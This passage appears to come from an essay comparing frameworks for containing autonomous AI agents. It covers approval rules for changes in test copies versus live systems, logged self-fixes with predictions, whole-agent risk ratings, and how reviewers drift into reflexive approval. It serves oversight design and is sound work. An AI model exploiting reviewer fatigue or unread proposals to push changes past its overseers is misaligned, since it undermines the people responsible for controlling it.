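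*Containing the Autonomous Operator* sorts an agent's actions, rather than its updates to itself, by what they do and where they happen. An agent may alter things freely in a developer's copy of the system, but it must notify someone when it does so in a rehearsal copy and needs approval in the live system. It needs approval to delete anything in either copy and may not delete anything in the live system. An owner could add the distinction between copies and the live system to the rule for self-updates. The warehouse agent could then try out any number of new scripts in a copy that can't place real orders, and the six questions would apply only to scripts it proposed to use in the live system. The paper's design also limits how many alterations an agent may make in a given period, much like the allowance in the sixth question.

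*HERA* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that measures quantum devices and has two classes of self-update. A second agent reviews each session and suggests edits to the instructions, and the operator approves or rejects each one. Entries in the log of past fixes take effect without approval, though the operator can reverse them. Each logged fix includes a prediction of what later sessions should show if it worked, and the reviewing agent checks those sessions against it. Automatic self-updates could include a similar prediction. If the warehouse agent cut its spare stock to 9 days and predicted no extra shortages by the end of March, whoever sampled that change in April would know to check whether shortages had increased by then.

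Other schemes rate a whole agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores agents on twelve aspects, including autonomy, persistence and the sensitivity of their data. It gives a typical autonomous agent 28 in total, an average of 2.33 per aspect, and places it in the high-risk tier. Such a rating can't distinguish a corrected phone number from a new spending limit. The rating could help an owner with several agents decide which should have the narrowest envelopes and the smallest allowances.

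*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also rates whole agents, using five levels of autonomy. It raises a serious objection to sending every unclear case to a reviewer. Supervisors of a competent system tend to start approving its actions by reflex, so the paper counts an agent as having human approval only if the approval log shows that people considered what they approved. An agent that works without approval within defined limits, with tested ways of stopping and recovering, may therefore be safer than one whose human supervisor has stopped paying attention.

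If the warehouse's reviewer has an hour a day and the rule sends her four hours' worth of proposals, she will at best glance at most of them. Until the owner has moved more of the agent's records into fields with envelopes, it would be safer to let the unread proposals lapse.
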